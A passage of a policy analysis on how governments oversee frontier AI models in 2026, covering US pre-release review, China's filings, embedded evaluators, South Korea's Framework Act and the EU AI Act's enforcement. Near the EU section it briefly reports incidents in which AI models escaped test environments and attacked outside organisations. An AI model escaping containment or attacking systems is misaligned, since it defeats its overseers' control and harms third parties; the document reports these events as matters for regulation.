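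These rules are binding and more precise than the American federal process, but they deal mainly with the content a model produces. The 2024 standard directed providers to pay attention to models that could deceive people, copy themselves, or help someone write malware or make biological weapons, but it set no pass mark for any of these abilities. Chinese officials may demand more in private, as American officials have done.

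The Interim Measures also apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, and they exempt research and products not offered to that public. If a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights for foreigners to download, the filing requirement doesn't seem to cover the release itself. Even when the same model powers an approved Chinese chatbot, the approval doesn't show whether the model would help a criminal attack a hospital in Brazil.

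### Problems that only a host has

A host government has to make decisions about a model that hardly anyone outside the company has seen, and the people who understand it best work for the developer. OpenAI's experts in Washington were useful because they knew the model well, but their employer wanted to launch it.

The warning that led to the action against Anthropic came from Amazon, which has a commercial interest as both an investor in Anthropic and a seller of its models. Amazon's chief executive raised security concerns with the Treasury secretary. Saif Khan, an adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that the government had not hired the experts it needed and called the resulting approvals "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complains that safety claims still depend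 on tests by the developers or by assessors the developers choose.

More staff would help CAISI, but timing would still be difficult. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. CAISI might have to test several at once, and every extra week of testing costs the developer sales.

Oversight may also cause the host country to lose its lead. Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the executive order in May but called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, saying the order might get in the way of America's lead over China. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks had telephoned that morning, concerned that a voluntary review could turn into licensing and slow American companies down. The draft allowed up to 90 days for the review, and the version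 signed in June cut this to 30. The Record reported that the industry had wanted 14.

When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, Sacks again warned that the United States could lose the race if it "bogged" itself down with rules that other countries would not follow. Fear of China can also be a reason for precautions, since an American model that was more dangerous or easier to steal would help China more.

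As the Congressional Research Service notes, a government that collects sensitive details about many models and cyber threats becomes a target for attackers. The NSA has an interest in powerful hacking tools for its own work, so it may judge them somewhat differently from an agency that only defends networks.

Finally, a model can be dangerous before its developer releases it. Someone might steal it, or the company might rely on it to write code and run experiments before anyone has found its faults. A review that encourages companies to submit nearly finished models will miss much of this period. SB 53's summaries of internal use cover part of it, but companies write those summaries themselves.

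### Evaluators inside companies and Amodei's proposals

In late 2026 two American developers began letting outsiders examine more of their internal work. On 15 October Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

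Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is useful, but bank examiners have legal powers, and the bank cannot end the arrangement. METR's staff are inside Anthropic because the company agreed to it. They can publish a warning but cannot order the company to stop training a model.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed making such access compulsory in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside frontier laboratories, and let the government block risky training. It would also make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. A law could make longer waits possible by applying them to every American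 developer, but it would not bind Chinese developers.

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December. The suspicion is reasonable, since start-ups would find the rules harder to afford and an established developer would benefit if its own employees helped write the tests. But the proposed law would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training, and it could exempt smaller companies, as SB 53 exempts them from its heavier duties. The details would matter more than who proposed the law. The present system isn't neutral either, since the largest developers have read the federal framework, unlike many of their smaller competitors.

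### What foreign governments can learn

A foreign government has to rely mostly on what a host or its companies choose to publish.

| Arrangement | What the developer hands over | Who decides | What a foreign government can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 and the framework | Access to a model for up to 30 days | The NSA director decides whether the model is covered | The text of the order, but not the threshold, the framework or the results |
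| CAISI testing | Access to a model and help from company experts | CAISI reports to officials but has no power over release | Very little since the public reports stopped |
| Trusted-partner list | Names of proposed partners | The company, according to the White House; the government, according to CNBC's sources | Only the names that companies or partners reveal |
| SB 53 | Public safety documents, confidential incident reports and internal-use summaries | The company sets its own limits and California enforces them | The public documents |
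| China's filing system | A self-assessment, test questions and blocked keywords | The CAC | Which services have approval, but not how they performed |
| Evaluators inside companies | Access to internal work, within agreed limits | The company agrees the access and the evaluators write the reports | The published reports, with redactions |

A regulator in Berlin assessing a new American model could read the developer's safety framework and perhaps a report from METR, but it could not find out whether the NSA had designated the model or what CAISI had found. These gaps also affect security, because if American banks receive a model several weeks early to repair their systems, German banks may have to repair theirs after attackers already have access to it.

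In August it was unclear whether foreign governments could become trusted partners, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…* (2026) raised the more basic question of whether the framework prevents developers from sharing their models with foreign governments at all. The confidentiality terms in the June order restrict what American officials can do with a developer's model. They don't stop the developer from showing it to others, but the unpublished framework might.

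## What importing countries have written into law

Most importing countries cannot make a foreign developer hand over its test results, but they can write their own rules for frontier models. Schwab and colleagues looked at the rules that twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer had written by 30 July 2026, and found many about general-purpose AI but very few that bind the companies that build it.

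### How the study worked

The sample contains the European Union (with France and Germany also counted separately), Britain, Switzerland, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, India, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Brazil, Chile, Peru, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. The researchers chose them for regional spread and because the team could read their languages. They scored each on its economy, defence, resources and computing, diplomacy, democratic institutions and role in international AI governance. Scores ran from 3.42 out of 10 for Kenya to 8.15 for France. The sample is varied but not random, and the researchers warn against generalising from it.

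A search of official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites found 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills that define general-purpose AI, or a type of it such as generative AI, or that respond to a risk specific to such models. A document qualified automatically if it addressed AI that people cannot control or shut down, or AI that gives significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

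From these, the team extracted 382 provisions in four areas: assessing risks large enough to disrupt a whole sector or cause a disaster; evaluating models and verifying claims about them; prohibiting certain uses or abilities and monitoring for breaches; and reporting serious incidents.

The team also recorded 205 "confirmed absences". They recorded an absence only after they had finished their search and an outside expert had reviewed the country's results without naming a missing document. In most policy trackers, a blank can mean either that a country has no rule or that nobody looked. South Africa has no provisions in any area, and its government withdrew a draft national AI policy in April 2026. The researchers accept that a better search could overturn some of the absences.

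The study has other limits. It records what documents require, not whether anyone obeys them, and it leaves out defence and national security, where many rules are secret. The team used AI-assisted translation for Korean, Arabic, Hebrew and German. It also used an AI model to help extract about 80% of its records, though a researcher checked each one against the original text. The four areas are based partly on the EU's AI Act, which partly explains the EU's high coverage. Because one record usually represents one section of a document, a long guideline can score higher than a short law.

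### Many rules, few of them binding

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas. The paper's conclusion gives fifteen, a count that leaves out subnational rules. Only 85 of the 382 provisions (22%) are in binding law, and 44 of those are from the EU and Brazil. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own. Britain has twelve, all in two statutes on online safety and crime, and none puts a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

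Of the 20 binding instruments, 15 do not define general-purpose AI, while nearly half of the non-binding ones do. Some laws don't need a definition. A law against deepfake election adverts, for example, can ban the advert without defining the model that made it. But a law meant to govern the models themselves needs a definition so that developers can tell whether it covers them.

Sixteen jurisdictions have a total of 136 provisions on testing, but only six of the provisions are binding. Ninety include self-assessment, and thirty allow for an independent third party. Most of the 136 specify a type of test but not what counts as a pass.

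The paper is inconsistent about how many of the six jurisdictions legally require developers to evaluate their models. Its abstract lists only the EU, but its detailed findings also include South Korea, under Article 30 of its law. On either count, none of the other jurisdictions can legally compel a frontier developer to test its model.

The study found 127 prohibitions, of which 90 ban a use of AI, 24 ban a capability and 13 ban a harmful outcome. A government can test for a dangerous capability before release, but usually discovers a forbidden use only after it has happened. More than half of the prohibitions include no method for detecting a breach. Only one concerns weapons of mass destruction, and none covers a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

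Incident reporting has the most gaps. A workable reporting duty needs someone to report to, an event that triggers the report, a deadline and a consequence for not reporting. Of 27 reporting provisions, only three have both a deadline and a consequence. Two are in EU law, and the third covers generative AI in Brazilian courts. Outside the EU, no developer has a binding duty to report a serious incident.

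### Why the duties fall on users

Governments have mostly imposed AI duties on organisations that a regulator already supervises. Schwab and colleagues count 144 public bodies with some role in governing general-purpose AI, and nearly four in five existed before they took on that role. A banking supervisor already knows which banks it oversees, has powers over them and receives their reports, so it can start asking them about AI without waiting for a new law.

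Guidelines can have real force even when they are not law. In 2026, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates issued guidance that calls for qualified outsiders to review the cybersecurity of banks' AI suppliers every year. The guidance is not a statute, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence. In Chile, the consumer agency recommended that companies be open about their use of AI. Businesses resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI, according to an expert interviewed for the research.

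The drawback is that a regulator has authority only over the companies it supervises. A central bank can ask a bank how it checks a rented model, but it can't order the model's developer to retrain it. Of the 97 provisions in sector-specific documents, only four concern evaluating the general-purpose model itself, and none of the four is enforceable.

Existing regulators also bring their existing rules about which incidents must be reported. A bank may have to report a data breach, a service failure or a suspicious payment. If a model gives thousands of customers bad advice without causing any of these, there may be no duty to report it, however much money the customers lose.

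### South Korea's Framework Act

South Korea has gone further than any other country in the sample. Its Framework Act on AI, also called the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. It applies to activities abroad that affect Korea's market or users, as the legal publisher Chambers explains. The Act covers "high-impact" AI, transparency about generative AI, and the safety of "high-performance" AI, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026).

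The high-performance category is aimed at frontier models. A system falls into it only if its training used at least 10²⁶ operations, it uses state-of-the-art technology, and it could have a broad and serious effect on people's basic rights. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the company may then have to manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life, and report on what it has done.

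The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Korean figure. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore fall into the EU's strictest class but outside South Korea's. When the Korean Act took effect, the government believed that no existing model met its conditions, according to Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*, so the duties for frontier developers may at first have applied to nobody.

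Another duty applies to foreign companies whether or not they have a high-performance model. A foreign AI company with no address or office in Korea must name a domestic representative if it meets any one of four conditions. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, lists them:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year
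- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least one million daily users in Korea over three months
- a previous fine for ignoring an order from the science ministry to stop or correct a violation.

The lawyer 이 (2026) explains in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?* that South Korea borrowed the domestic representative requirement from its telecoms and privacy laws. The representative gives the government somebody in Korea to deal with. They submit the safety reports for high-performance AI, ask the ministry whether a product counts as high-impact, and help keep the required safety documents accurate. If the representative breaks the law in doing this work, the law treats the breach as the developer's own, so the developer can't blame the representative.

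The fine for failing to name a representative is 20 million won, about $13,000, whether it is the first offence or the third. Anthropic took in that much revenue roughly every ten seconds in the first nine months of 2026. The ministry's power to order a company to suspend or correct a violation is probably a more serious threat.

The government is deferring most investigations and fines for at least a year, except for serious harm such as deaths or human-rights violations. ZDNet Korea's *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only company that had registered a representative by August 2026. The ministry planned to press the other foreign companies and meet them before the end of the year.

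The law may soon change. In November the national AI strategy committee decided to amend the Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026).

### A hospital in Seoul

Suppose a hospital in Seoul uses software to decide which emergency patients a doctor should see first. A Korean company built the software on an American developer's model.

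The *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), in CSET's translation, lists health care as a high-impact area, a category for systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights. The Korean software company would therefore probably need a risk-management plan, a way to explain the software's results, safeguards for users, human oversight and records of the steps it had taken.

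The hospital's own duties are less clear. The Act covers companies that develop AI or offer products and services that use it. In November the lawyer Kang Ji-won warned that a lender using its own AI to assess loans might argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so need not tell applicants about the system (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). Kang asked the government to rule out this reading. The hospital could similarly argue that it provides treatment, not AI.

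If the software keeps underestimating chest pain in women, the hospital can stop using it, and the Korean company can add a warning or change how the software ranks symptoms. But if the fault lies in the American model, only its developer can correct the original. The developer has no duty under that part of the Act to look for the problem unless the model meets all three high-performance conditions. It might have had to name a representative in Seoul, but that alone wouldn't oblige it to retrain the model.

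The Act gives little guidance on how the developer and the company running the service should share liability if a patient dies. At the same seminar, Chung Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly's research service, raised a harder case, in which a model works when the developer supplies it but develops a fault after an update. The hospital's contract with the software company may settle who pays, but both may lack the bargaining power to get useful promises from the American developer.

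The Act also doesn't create a channel for reporting serious incidents. In the summer, the science ministry was consulting on a notice for high-performance AI, which may fill part of the gap. The hospital might have to report the death under medical rules, but ten hospitals could each report one death without anyone noticing that they all used the same model. Schwab and colleagues found no body responsible for compiling such reports in any of the twenty jurisdictions.

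### The same hospital in Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya

Japan passed a law in 2025 to promote AI, but the law sets no fines. Schwab and colleagues found no binding Japanese rule aimed at general-purpose AI. Japan relies more on government purchasing. Under a June 2026 guideline, ministries should use checklists when they buy generative AI, with tests before release and again after a major update. The guideline would not cover a private hospital in Tokyo or an American developer that didn't sell to the government.

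The lack of binding law may make Japan look more permissive than it is. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", and cited the government's exclusion of certain telecoms suppliers on security grounds. This is one person's account. A Japanese company that depends on the ministry's goodwill also has more reason to obey than a developer in California does.

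India's AI Governance Guidelines, published in November 2025, call for human approval before an AI system takes a critical action on its own, and for a national database of AI incidents that companies could report to without fear of punishment. A hospital in Delhi could follow this advice, but nothing would force the model's developer to do so. India's one binding instrument in the study covers online intermediaries, such as social-media platforms, which can lose their legal protection for what users post. Separate guidance from CERT-In, India's computer-emergency team, says organisations should report certain events, including attacks that use AI, within six hours. This might help if someone hacked the hospital, but it wouldn't help with an error in the software's assessment of a patient.

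Brazil's main AI bill, PL 2338/2023, would go much further. It would require developers to assess risks, evaluate their systems and report serious incidents, though it leaves the reporting deadline to regulators. The bill was still in committee on 30 July 2026, more than three years after its introduction. So far, Brazil's binding AI rules cover crime, elections and the courts. Courts must report harm caused by their AI systems within 72 hours, but hospitals have no such duty under these rules.

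Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill of February 2026 would also require developers to assess their systems. It would create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers and a scheme for approving AI auditors. This bill was in committee too, so a hospital in Nairobi could expect little from it yet.

| Country | Main instrument | What it requires of a foreign developer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Framework Act | Risk management if a model meets all three conditions; a local representative if the company meets any one of four and has no Korean office | In force since January 2026, with most fines deferred |
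| Japan | AI promotion law and procurement guideline | No binding duties for general-purpose AI; tests if it sells to the government | Law passed in 2025; current guideline issued in June 2026 |
| India | AI Governance Guidelines | Nothing binding | Published in November 2025 |
| Brazil | PL 2338/2023 | Would require risk assessment, evaluation and incident reports | In committee on 30 July 2026 |
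| Kenya | Artificial Intelligence Bill | Would require risk assessment and evaluation, with a commissioner to enforce them | In committee on 30 July 2026 |

Some of the strictest proposals come from countries with small AI industries, perhaps because these countries have less to lose from strict rules, though Schwab and colleagues leave this question open. Nigeria and Chile have similar bills, and neither has passed. Universities, companies and civil-society groups all opposed Chile's bill at public hearings, and the government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it.

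### The case for regulating deployment first

Leicht, like Hacker and colleagues, thinks the best opportunity for importing countries is to regulate how people use AI. Schwab and colleagues reply that most importing countries already do. These countries' rules mainly cover public services, purchasing, online platforms and banks.

Importing countries have good reasons for this choice besides weakness. The same model can write a hospital's newsletter or rank its emergency patients, and only the second use needs close medical supervision. Unlike the developer, the hospital can also see its patients and staff.

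Some of a system's abilities also come from how people deploy it. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that a modest model can become a powerful agent when given tools, memory and the ability to work in repeated steps. It can also do better with more computing power while it answers. A capability that would otherwise need 10²⁶ training operations might then need only 10²⁴, far below both the Korean and the European thresholds, so rules based only on training would miss such a system.

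But deployers cannot fix problems that come from how the developer trained the model. Schwab and colleagues note, for example, that whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety tuning. A hospital could test its triage software for years without learning whether the underlying model can produce such images or help someone make a biological weapon.

Ansari's own results support this objection. Many of the tools for controlling AI at the point of use already exist in some form, but they work best when the company running the model cooperates. A person who retrains an open-weight model can remove its built-in safeguards. None of the twenty mechanisms Ansari examined was adequate against a highly capable state.

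Deployment rules are therefore a sensible first step for a country like Kenya, whose residents will encounter many of AI's everyday failures in banks, hospitals and government offices. But preventing a catastrophe that begins with the model itself requires someone to examine the model before release and have the power to make the developer change it.

An importing country can still ask for safety evidence when it buys AI software. A Korean or Japanese health ministry could refuse to pay for software unless the supplier showed how the underlying model had performed in safety tests. One hospital's order would hardly matter to a frontier developer, but the developer might provide the evidence if several large economies asked for it.

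## How far market access lets an importer regulate a foreign developer

The European Union already combines the buying power of 27 member states, including several large economies, in a single market of 450 million consumers. Its AI Act sets conditions, called market-access rules, for any developer that wants to sell anywhere in that market. No other importer has tried to regulate frontier developers so directly, so the Act is the best available test of what an importer with a large market can achieve.

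### How the Act applies to a company in California

A developer comes under the EU AI Act when it places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it has its headquarters. Placing a model on the market means supplying it there for the first time in the course of business, whether for money or for free. This includes offering access through a programming interface and publishing the weights for download.

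Every such developer must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The policy institute interface notes that the transparency requirements exempt models released under free and open-source licences, unless they pose a "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause.

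The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will, and can then argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk based on its capabilities. That power will matter more as better algorithms let developers reach dangerous capabilities with less computation.

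A developer outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative there before it releases the model. The representative keeps the documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If the representative believes the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. The developer of an open-source model needs a representative only if the model poses a systemic risk.

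The developer of a systemic-risk model must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. It must report serious incidents and protect both the model and the computers that hold it. These duties began in August 2025 for new models. Developers have until August 2027 to make older ones comply, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

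### The Code of Practice

The Act states these duties in general terms. A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet them. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all developers of general-purpose models, and its safety and security chapter is for the few developers of models with systemic risk.

Under the safety chapter, a company writes a framework for managing risks and gives the AI Office a report on each model before release. The company must consider four risks in particular: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. The deadline for a first incident report ranges from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms.

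The Commission's page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and the list contains no Chinese developer. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance in another way.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

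The Commission could not enforce any of this for the first year, because its powers over general-purpose models did not begin until 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks those powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | Demand documents and answers | First used on 24 August |
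| Evaluation | Test a model, or have experts test it, with access that can include source code | None announced |
| Corrective measures | Require a developer to comply or to reduce a risk | None announced |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Limit a model's availability in the EU or remove it from the market | None announced |
| Fine | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None announced |

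These fines are large enough to affect a frontier developer. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue from the first nine months of 2026 would be almost $1 billion.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, took effect on 27 July. It delayed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks emergency patients, until December 2027. High-risk systems built into regulated products have until August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It did not delay the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

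The Omnibus made the AI Office solely responsible for supervising AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. OpenAI avoids dealing with up to 27 national regulators, but the change adds to the work of an office that has few staff. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people shortly before enforcement began.

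### The first requests and the OpenAI and Anthropic cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office expected companies to already have their documentation, a representative, and either a signature on the Code or another way of complying.

The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it.

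In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but that the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

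In November the Commission asked for further details about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

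Both incidents happened during testing, and the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so lawyers doubt that it covers them. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the EU can regulate the models that Europeans buy, but this law gives it little power over what happens in a laboratory abroad, even when an agent escapes and attacks a European company.

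The Act still gives the Commission some information before release, through the duty to notify and the Code's model reports. That is more than most importers get. But a developer could keep a powerful model off the EU market for months by using it only inside its American offices, and a market-access rule is weakest during that time.

### Does one market set the standard for all?

The EU's influence could extend well beyond its own market, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford called the "Brussels effect" in 2012. Companies may find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere, or other governments may copy the EU's rules. The usual example is the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. Companies rebuilt their data systems to comply with it and then had little reason to run weaker systems elsewhere.

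AI may be different because developers can divide their compliance by market. Schwab and colleagues summarise the argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere but give European customers the full documentation and everyone else the minimum. Building the model is the expensive part, so keeping two sets of paperwork afterwards costs little. They also cite the opposing argument that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself. On this view, signatories follow the Code worldwide because customising a model for each market would be expensive.

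Each argument fits a different kind of requirement, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a developer would earn €100 million in profit from selling in the EU, before paying €5 million to meet a new requirement. Applying the requirement in other countries too would cost another €4 million, perhaps because some customers there dislike the change. Keeping a separate European version instead would cost €1 million if only the documents differ and €30 million if the model needs different training.

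| Illustrative requirement | Profit with one standard everywhere | Profit with a separate version | Profit with no release | Developer's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra documents, in the EU | €91m | €94m | 0 | Separate version |
| Different training, in the EU | €91m | €65m | 0 | One standard |
| Different training, in a country worth €3m | −€6m | −€32m | 0 | No release |

On this reasoning, some of the Act's duties should spread more easily than others. A developer can't protect its weights from theft in Europe alone, and once it has tested whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, the results apply everywhere. But it can give its report to the AI Office without showing it to anyone else.

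Safeguards added after training are easier to vary by country. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X over its Grok tool, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform. The case fell under the Digital Services Act rather than the AI Act, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* notes. For all users, X stopped Grok's account from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, but it blocked the generation of some similar images only in countries where they were illegal.

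It is hard to tell how much the Act has changed frontier models so far. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published safety frameworks before the Code existed, and California now requires such frameworks too. A developer that tests its models more carefully in 2026 might be responding to EU law, to California law or to its own concerns.

Other governments have taken up the same subject as the EU more than they have adopted its legal duties. Of the jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues studied, only South Korea has joined the EU in tying legal duties to a property of the model itself.

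Christoph (2026) argues in *The EU's Real AI Leverage* that the EU could spread its rules by making them easy to reuse. If every model report stated which version the evaluators tested, what access they had, how they tried to bring out dangerous abilities and which hazards they covered, a regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could read it and decide whether it was good enough. If every company used its own format, each regulator would probably ask for a different report. This version of the Brussels effect would spread information and let each country set its own limits. But developers or the AI Office would have to share reports that the Code doesn't require them to publish in full.

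### Late release and no release

A developer can also avoid a rule by releasing a product late in the EU, or not at all. There are several well-known cases.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Arrived in July 2023, almost four months after the United States and Britain | The Irish privacy regulator's questions |
| Meta AI assistant | Arrived in March 2025, about 18 months after its first American release | Privacy regulators' objections to training on Europeans' posts |
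| Meta's Llama models that handle images | From 2024, the licence excluded people and companies based in the EU | What Meta called an "unpredictable" regulatory environment |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived in spring 2025, about five months after the United States | The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law |

None of these cases shows that the AI Act's systemic-risk duties keep frontier models out of Europe. The known reasons mostly concern privacy and competition, and companies have an interest in blaming regulation for delays that also have commercial causes. OpenAI released GPT-5 in the EU and elsewhere in August 2025, days after the duties began. But the Commission could not yet fine anyone, so that release is weak evidence of how developers will behave when a duty becomes expensive.

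A delay can benefit Europeans, for example if a regulator finds a serious fault and the developer spends two months fixing it. But in the meantime they go without a useful product, and European companies may have to defend their networks with weaker tools than the attackers have.

Withholding an open-weight model protects people even less. Meta's licence stopped a start-up in Lyon from building on the excluded Llama models, but it let Europeans use products that companies elsewhere had built with them. A criminal could simply ignore the licence. The EU would therefore still be exposed to much of the risk, despite losing some of the business.

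### How the United States pushes back through trade

A developer that dislikes a foreign rule can also ask its own government for help. The US government's main legal tool is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US Trade Representative investigate a foreign practice, consult the government responsible and hear from the public. If the practice proves unreasonable or discriminatory and burdens American commerce, the United States can respond with tariffs or restrictions on services. Section 301 became more important in February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of President Trump's tariffs did not authorise them.

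France was an early target of US tariff threats. It introduced a 3% tax on large digital companies' revenue in 2019, and a US investigation found that the tax discriminated against American firms. The US government announced tariffs of 25% on $1.3 billion of French goods, including cosmetics and handbags, but suspended them before collecting any, and France kept its tax.

Canada gave way more quickly. Its digital services tax was also 3%, with the first payments due on 30 June 2025. Trump broke off trade talks over the tax on 27 June, and two days later Canada announced that it would repeal it. Canada had much more to lose than the EU, because about three-quarters of its goods exports go to the United States, compared with about a fifth of the EU's exports outside the bloc. The talks resumed, but giving up the tax didn't protect Canada for long. Trump raised tariffs on many Canadian goods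 to 35% in August and broke off talks again in October over a television advert.

The United States can write similar limits into trade agreements. In November 2025 the American and South Korean governments published a joint fact sheet on a deal that lowered American tariffs on Korean cars. The fact sheet included a commitment that American companies would not face discrimination or "unnecessary barriers" in digital rules, including those on network fees and platforms. South Korea's AI law still took effect two months later. But if Seoul ordered an American developer to suspend a model, the United States could argue that the order was an unnecessary barrier.

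The EU's position is less settled. In a joint statement in August 2025, the EU and the United States promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The Commission insisted that its digital laws were not up for negotiation. Days later, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or rules that he considered discriminatory. In December 2025, after the EU fined X €120 million, the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral AI as a possible target.

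The disagreement continued through 2026. In the autumn, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, acknowledged that Washington opposed international AI regulation but said the EU would keep enforcing its own rules (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, the Financial Times reported that the EU hoped a weaker Trump would make a global agreement more likely. However, the president can still open Section 301 investigations without congressional approval.

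American pressure may have made the Commission more cautious, but the Omnibus is weak evidence of this. Its amendments delayed rules for high-risk systems, which affect thousands of European companies and depend on technical standards that were not ready. They did not change the duties that fall most heavily on American frontier developers. If the US government was trying to weaken those duties, it had not succeeded by the end of 2026. It may have had little reason to try, since complying cost the developers little.

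### Leicht's case against trying

Leicht thinks middle powers should give up on regulating frontier development. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht accepts that market-access rules formally regulate only what a company sells, but argues that if a company must change how it develops a model to enter a vital market, the rule regulates development in practice, and the US government will treat it as an attempt to do so.

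Leicht praises the Code's safety chapter as a way of implementing the Act, but expects enforcement to fail once it becomes burdensome, because developers can call on the US administration for help and use their own economic power. Any transparency beyond what California already requires may not have been worth the effort.

Timing is also part of the argument. Rules like the GDPR spread when few politicians were paying attention and technical officials could settle the details. By the time opposition grew, companies had already built their systems around the rules. AI is now a major political issue in Washington, so opposition comes much earlier. Leicht doubts that even a Democratic administration would welcome European regulation of American companies.

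Leicht also argues that trying to regulate foreign developers does harm. American opponents can dismiss safety rules as "European-style", which makes them harder to pass in the United States, the one Western country that could apply them directly. Middle powers use up bargaining power that they need for trade and defence, and safety advocates lose credibility at home if they seem to put a global mission ahead of their own country's interests. Leicht recommends that middle powers instead work on defences against AI misuse and on protecting their economies.

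The best evidence against Leicht is that the EU's AI Act has already obliged frontier developers to answer questions. Under California's law, developers report incidents to California, and the US federal government had stopped publishing its test results. Without the AI Act, European officials would have had to rely on whatever OpenAI and Anthropic chose to tell them about the summer's incidents. The EU could also fine a large developer hundreds of times as much as California can seek for a single violation.

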